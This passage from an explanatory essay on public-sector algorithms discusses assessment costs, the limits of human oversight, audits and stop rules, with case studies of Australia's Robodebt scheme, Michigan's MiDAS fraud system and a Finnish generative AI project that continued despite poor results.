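The objection also limits what can be inferred from approval. An assessment that lists no serious harms shows only that the team didn't think of any. It can be weak evidence of safety, as can a red-team exercise that finds no problems.

### The cost of the paperwork

Assessments can delay useful systems. In the Dutch study, they took from a week to 18 months. Organisations complained of repeated questions, overlap with privacy assessments and a form that was too burdensome for simple algorithms.

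Five hours of meetings with four to seven people takes 20 to 35 hours of staff time, which costs £800 to £1,400 at £40 an hour, plus the legal research. Delay can cost much more. For the earlier example of a system worth £300,000 a year, a week's delay costs about £5,800 and an 18-month delay costs £450,000. But an assessment that runs alongside the design work may not delay anything, so its total duration can overstate the cost.

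These figures support starting assessments early and reserving the full assessment for systems that can seriously affect people. Blijden and colleagues recommend a short preliminary test to decide which systems need the full assessment, and a shorter form that concentrates on human rights. Someone independent would need to check the preliminary test, because an optimistic team could use it to avoid the full assessment. Cutting the questions about alternatives would save little time, and they are among the few that can show a project is unnecessary.

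### Green's burden of proof

Most of these rules assume that an agency may use an algorithm once it has described the risks and added safeguards. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people often can't provide the oversight these policies expect, partly because they tend to defer to the algorithm. The promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and leave a junior official to take the blame for its mistakes.

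Green proposes a two-stage process before an agency can adopt an algorithm. First, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Then the public could review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This resembles the demand that developers justify predictive systems, but it adds a test of the people who will use them.

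It isn't enough to show that people catch some of the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose three ways of choosing benefit claims find the same number of frauds, but differ in how many of 1,000 honest claimants they wrongly put under investigation:

| Method | Honest claimants wrongly investigated |
|---|---|
| Investigators without the model | 60 |
| Model alone | 90 |
| Investigators who check the model's choices | 70 |

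The ministry could truthfully report that oversight prevented 20 of the model's 90 errors. But the model with oversight still harms ten more people than the investigators did without the model. Green's approach would require the ministry to publish the whole comparison, and the ministry would struggle to justify the model unless it brought some other large benefit.

Green's proposal deals with optimism more directly than a questionnaire does, because a confident forecast wouldn't count as evidence. But public approval takes time, and elected representatives can share an agency's hopes or vote along party lines. Like the similar demand for predictive systems, the proposal could also keep a bad existing process in place.

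The evidence may also be hard to get without using the system. An agency can test oversight on old or invented cases, but staff may behave differently when they know that nobody's money is at stake. The approving body could authorise only a pilot at first, with a limit on the number of claimants and a requirement that an official decide before any payment stops. It would then vote on full adoption only after seeing the results.

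## Monitoring outcomes and deciding to stop

Scrutiny tends to fall once a system is live. The officials who approved it turn to other proposals, and the team reports how many cases the system handles, which does not measure how many it gets right. People may also mistake a launch for a success. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit claimants. Within six months of its launch, supporters were hailing it as a technological triumph, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

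Few people complain when a system harms them. Some don't realise the decision was wrong, while others can't find the documents to prove it or can't face the process of complaining.

People also treat money already spent as a reason to spend more. Suppose a ministry has spent £4m on a system, needs another £2m to finish it, and now expects only £1.5m of benefits. The £4m is gone either way, and carrying on would lose another £500,000, but stopping feels like wasting the £4m. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had. Optimism adds to the problem, because a sponsor who talks the expected benefits up to £2.5m can make the last £2m look worth spending.

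### Appeals and audits

A benefits system might make 1,000 decisions in a month, of which claimants appeal 40 and win 30. If the appeals body judges correctly, at least 3% of the decisions are wrong. The agency can't conclude that the other 97% are right, because nobody has checked the 960 decisions that claimants didn't appeal.

The agency can estimate the real error rate by picking 100 of the 1,000 decisions at random and having experienced staff decide each case again without seeing the original answer. If this audit finds 20 errors, the estimated error rate for all the decisions is 20%, with a likely range of roughly 13% to 29%. That would be about 200 wrong decisions, of which the appeals corrected 30.

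Auditors make mistakes too. If they mark 5% of correct decisions as errors and 5% of errors as correct, an audit that finds 20 errors in 100 decisions implies a true error rate of about 17%. The agency can measure how often auditors make mistakes by giving some cases to two auditors and seeing how often they disagree.

Trends in appeals can also mislead. If appeals fall from 40 one month to 20 the next, the system may have improved, or claimants may have been put off by hearing that appeals take a year. People whom a system wrongly overpays have no reason to appeal, so an audit should cover every kind of decision, not just refusals. Appeals are still worth studying because they arrive without a search, and a tribunal's reasons can reveal a fault that affects thousands of other cases.

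### How Robodebt worked

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, questioned 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what happened.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers often told the tax office only what they paid over a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had long compared the tax office's figures with what claimants declared. Each year its staff reviewed about 20,000 cases where an overpayment looked most likely, and asked employers for details if the claimant couldn't explain the difference.

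In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past years, mostly online. Claimants now had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't reply, or confirmed only the annual total, the system spread that total evenly over the period and treated the result as their fortnightly earnings.

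Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits from January to June. She owes nothing, but averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the system would calculate that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. The department would demand A$5,850 and could add a 10% penalty.

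The government first expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7bn over five years. After it extended the scheme to more years of old records, it budgeted for savings of A$4.77bn by 2022. The Attorney-General's Department reports that the scheme saved about A$406m and cost A$971m, a net loss of A$565m.

The department's own experience should have made it doubt the forecast. Staff had already reviewed the most promising cases from each year, so the rest were likely to yield much less money each. And a discrepancy didn't prove that anyone had been overpaid.

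Estimates of the number of people affected vary. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* counts about 433,000 people with debts totalling A$1.73bn, while Information Age's *Crude and cruel* says 526,000 people received debt notices. Some people took out loans or drew on their pension savings to pay. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and the commission was confident there were other such deaths.

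### Five years of warnings

Officials had evidence against the scheme before it began and kept receiving more.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the law; an internal analysis finds that over 95% of averaged debts differ from manual calculations | Officials remove any mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot don't respond, far more than the budget assumed | A written briefing on the results never goes to the head of the department |
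| January 2017 | Newspapers, charities and the department's own staff report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and adjust the process, but keep averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging is unlawful | The department doesn't appeal, and carries on with other cases |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises, in draft, that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
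| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same conclusion | The advice takes five weeks to reach the minister, who stops averaging in November |

The number of appeals can reveal little about the scale of a problem. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because it relied on averaging, and 114 in which the tribunal accepted averaging. The department lost about four in five of these cases. But there was only about one such ruling for every 800 people with a debt, so an official who looked only at the number of appeals would have seen little cause for concern. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which made it easier for the department to correct individual cases and ignore the wider problem with averaging.

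The department also judged the scheme by a measure that couldn't expose its main fault. It announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate, but neither figure measured errors. If a claimant never saw the letter, the system averaged that person's income and usually raised a debt, which the department could count as a success. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

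The scheme ended after two claimants, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to court in 2019. The government conceded Amato's case that November and closed the scheme in June 2020. It refunded A$746m to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751bn. It also settled a class action for A$112m in compensation, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says more than half the recipients got less than A$300. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475m.

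### Optimism, pressure and concealment

Some of Robodebt's failings look like honest optimism. Officials overestimated the number and size of the debts they would find and how many people would reply. They expected claimants to do almost everything online, then had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions. Two officials who developed the idea believed that the department had "always" used averaging, and the commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that its planned use was unlawful.

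Other failings came from pressure. Officials knew how much ministers wanted savings, and several people acknowledged that they had developed the proposal in a hurry. One official described a fear of delivering bad news. The commission concluded that the focus on savings meant "it was never an option to stop".

Officials also hid evidence, which neither optimism nor haste explains. The commission found that one senior official deliberately misled Cabinet, and that the head of the department knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. She told the commission that her failure to correct it was an oversight. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. He rejected that finding. In 2017 officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman,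 who investigates complaints about government, and gave a false explanation when he pressed for it. The head of the department also decided that a consultancy should not deliver its nearly finished report on the scheme's faults.

Concealment by some officials then gave others a reason to be confident. The Ombudsman relied on the departments' assurances and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers cited that report for years. One minister, who took office in December 2017, may have believed the scheme was lawful because his department told him so, but the commission still blamed him for not checking.

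The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees officials' conduct, found that some people "relied too heavily on assumptions and entrenched legal views". In 2024 it concluded that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

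Better forecasting might have corrected the savings estimates, but Cabinet still would not have seen the 2014 legal advice, because people who knew about it had reason to withhold it.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan made a similar mistake, though no comparable cover-up of legal advice is known. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. The system could issue a fraud accusation without any official reviewing the case, and the penalty was four times the disputed amount. It sent questions to some people through online accounts they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for an accusation.

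The state later reviewed a first group of 22,427 accusations that the system had made by itself and found that 93% were wrong. By the time the full review ended in 2017, the state had examined 62,784 accusations and reversed about 70% of them.

| Who made the accusation | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The system, with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

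The difference may be partly due to the kinds of cases staff handled, so it doesn't prove that they prevented half of the errors. Even when staff took part, the agency was wrong in more than two out of five accusations.

### Why human review isn't enough

Governments often respond to such failures by requiring a person to check each decision. Some of the 41 policies that Green reviewed restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, others stress that staff may depart from its advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green doubts all three approaches and says the vast majority of research supports him.

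The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers have often found it in laboratory studies, including in aviation and healthcare. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no evidence of it in three Dutch experiments, including the one with civil servants mentioned earlier. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, in this case about the person's ethnic background.

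| Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No evidence | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No evidence | Yes, for both kinds of advice |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but the experiment couldn't test this. Officials might also differ from the public in other ways, or answer surveys more carefully than they handle real cases.

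These results contradict Green less than they seem to. If people follow half of an algorithm's wrong predictions and half of an expert's, they show no automation bias by this test, but half of the algorithm's errors still get through. Experiments on hypothetical cases also can't show how carefully an official checks the two-hundredth case of the week.

Selective adherence could lead to unfair outcomes even when the system itself is evenhanded. If a system wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in each of two groups, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes in one group but only a fifth in the other, the final error rates are 5% and 8%. An agency should therefore compare error rates before and after human review.

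Robodebt shows how a human check can leave the underlying rule unchanged. In 2017 the department added a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. Yet over the next three financial years, between about 52% and 66% of debts still relied on averaging. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, recognised that the process lacked the information it needed. She told her supervisor, a help desk, her director and an assistant director, and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, but the scheme continued. To be effective, reviewers need to report errors to someone who has the authority to stop the system and who must give reasons if they let it continue.

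### Projects that continue without results

A project can continue even when nobody hides its failures. *AI innovation at the boundaries* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) draws on nearly a year and a half of observation at a Finnish public organisation that was developing a generative AI tool to support decisions by claims specialists. The tool repeatedly fell short of what had been promised, but the project went on.

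*Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, by Choroszewicz and Rannisto, identifies nine justifications that kept an algorithmic tool project going even though the tool's performance remained limited. The most persuasive combination was that the tool would make work faster, reduce the mental load on staff and treat citizens more fairly. Together, these aims convinced people across different groups that the project should continue. People also treated the tool's desirability as a sign that it was valuable.

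The team came to see failure as a normal part of innovation and a reason to try something else. This attitude suits an early experiment, but it makes evidence against the project hard to recognise. It was hard to tell why the tool failed, so nobody could say what result would justify stopping. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail*, attention moved from the tool's limits to the changes required of users and the organisation, such as better staff training, better prompts or a different document format.

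The team also expected newer language models to solve the problem, and was wrong several times. The hope was understandable because models have improved quickly, but a sponsor can turn it into a testable prediction. The team could keep 200 past cases with agreed answers, run each new model on them, and state in advance what score a model must reach and by what date. If the models improve and the tool still doesn't help staff, the model probably wasn't the main problem.

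The researchers studied one tool in one organisation and didn't try to measure how often such projects persist. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. The most common reason was that the agency doubted whether the system worked. Amsterdam withdrew its welfare model in 2023 for a similar reason. Protests, press investigations and court cases also contributed to many of the 61 decisions, often in combination.

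That suggests agencies can recognise failure, and that outside pressure often helps them act on it. But the study covers only systems whose cancellation became public, so it can't show how many failing systems are still running or whether agencies usually stop them in time.

### Setting the rules before launch

As with a pilot, a sponsor can make stopping easier by agreeing on the conditions in advance. For the ministry's benefit-fraud model, the rules might look like this:

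| What the ministry watches | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 100 decisions a month | 10 or more errors | Pause the model and run a larger audit |
| Frauds found per 1,000 flagged claims | Fewer than 60 for three months in a row | Cancel, unless a different benefit justifies the cost |
| Tribunal rulings | A ruling that the method itself is unlawful | Pause all similar decisions until the ministry appeals or gets independent legal advice |
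| Claimants who don't reply | More than 25% | Stop treating silence as evidence; contact people another way |
| Time since approval | 24 months | Approval expires |

The audit rule shows why a threshold needs some arithmetic. If 5% of the model's decisions are wrong, the rate the ministry has decided to tolerate, an audit of 100 decisions will find ten or more errors only about 3% of the time. If 20% are wrong, the audit will almost certainly find that many. But if 10% are wrong, twice the acceptable rate, the model will pass a single audit about 45% of the time and three in a row only about 9% of the time.

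Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. A model with the acceptable 5% error rate has about a 29% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly audits, so a single failure should lead to a pause and a larger audit rather than cancellation. At two hours per case and £40 an hour, the monthly audits cost £96,000 a year, which is reasonable for a system that can put people under investigation but too much for one that books meeting rooms.

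Someone outside the project should receive the appeal data and audit results. The royal commission recommended that the government consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also proposed setting up a system to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, publishing significant rulings, and keeping written records of the assumptions behind forecast savings. An auditor could later use those records to see, for instance, that the department had expected far more people to reply than the 40% who did.

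An outside body offers little protection if it depends on the project for its facts, as Australia's Ombudsman did. The tribunal should therefore send its rulings directly to the outside body, and auditors should draw their own sample from the database, because a project team that picks the cases can leave out the worst ones.

A system with an expiry date stops unless its sponsor makes the case for it again, this time with results instead of forecasts, so nobody has to make a case against the system to end it. Renewal can still become a habit. The US Congress set expiry dates for parts of the Patriot Act, its 2001 anti-terrorism law, and then extended them several times. A ministry can reduce this risk by requiring a new audit before renewal and giving the decision to someone who didn't approve the system originally.

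None of these rules will be credible if the ministry can't manage without the system. The ministry should have a contract it can leave without a large penalty, and it should keep enough trained staff to restart the old process. Before cancelling the system, the ministry should also compare it with the old process, because a model that is wrong 10% of the time may be better than caseworkers who are wrong 15% of the time.

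Stopping a system doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. In the audit example, about 170 people would still have wrong decisions that appeals had not corrected. The ministry should suspend recovery of money from people whose decisions share the fault, reopen their cases without waiting for them to apply, and repay them where necessary. It should set aside money for this before launch, so that the cost doesn't become another reason to deny the fault.
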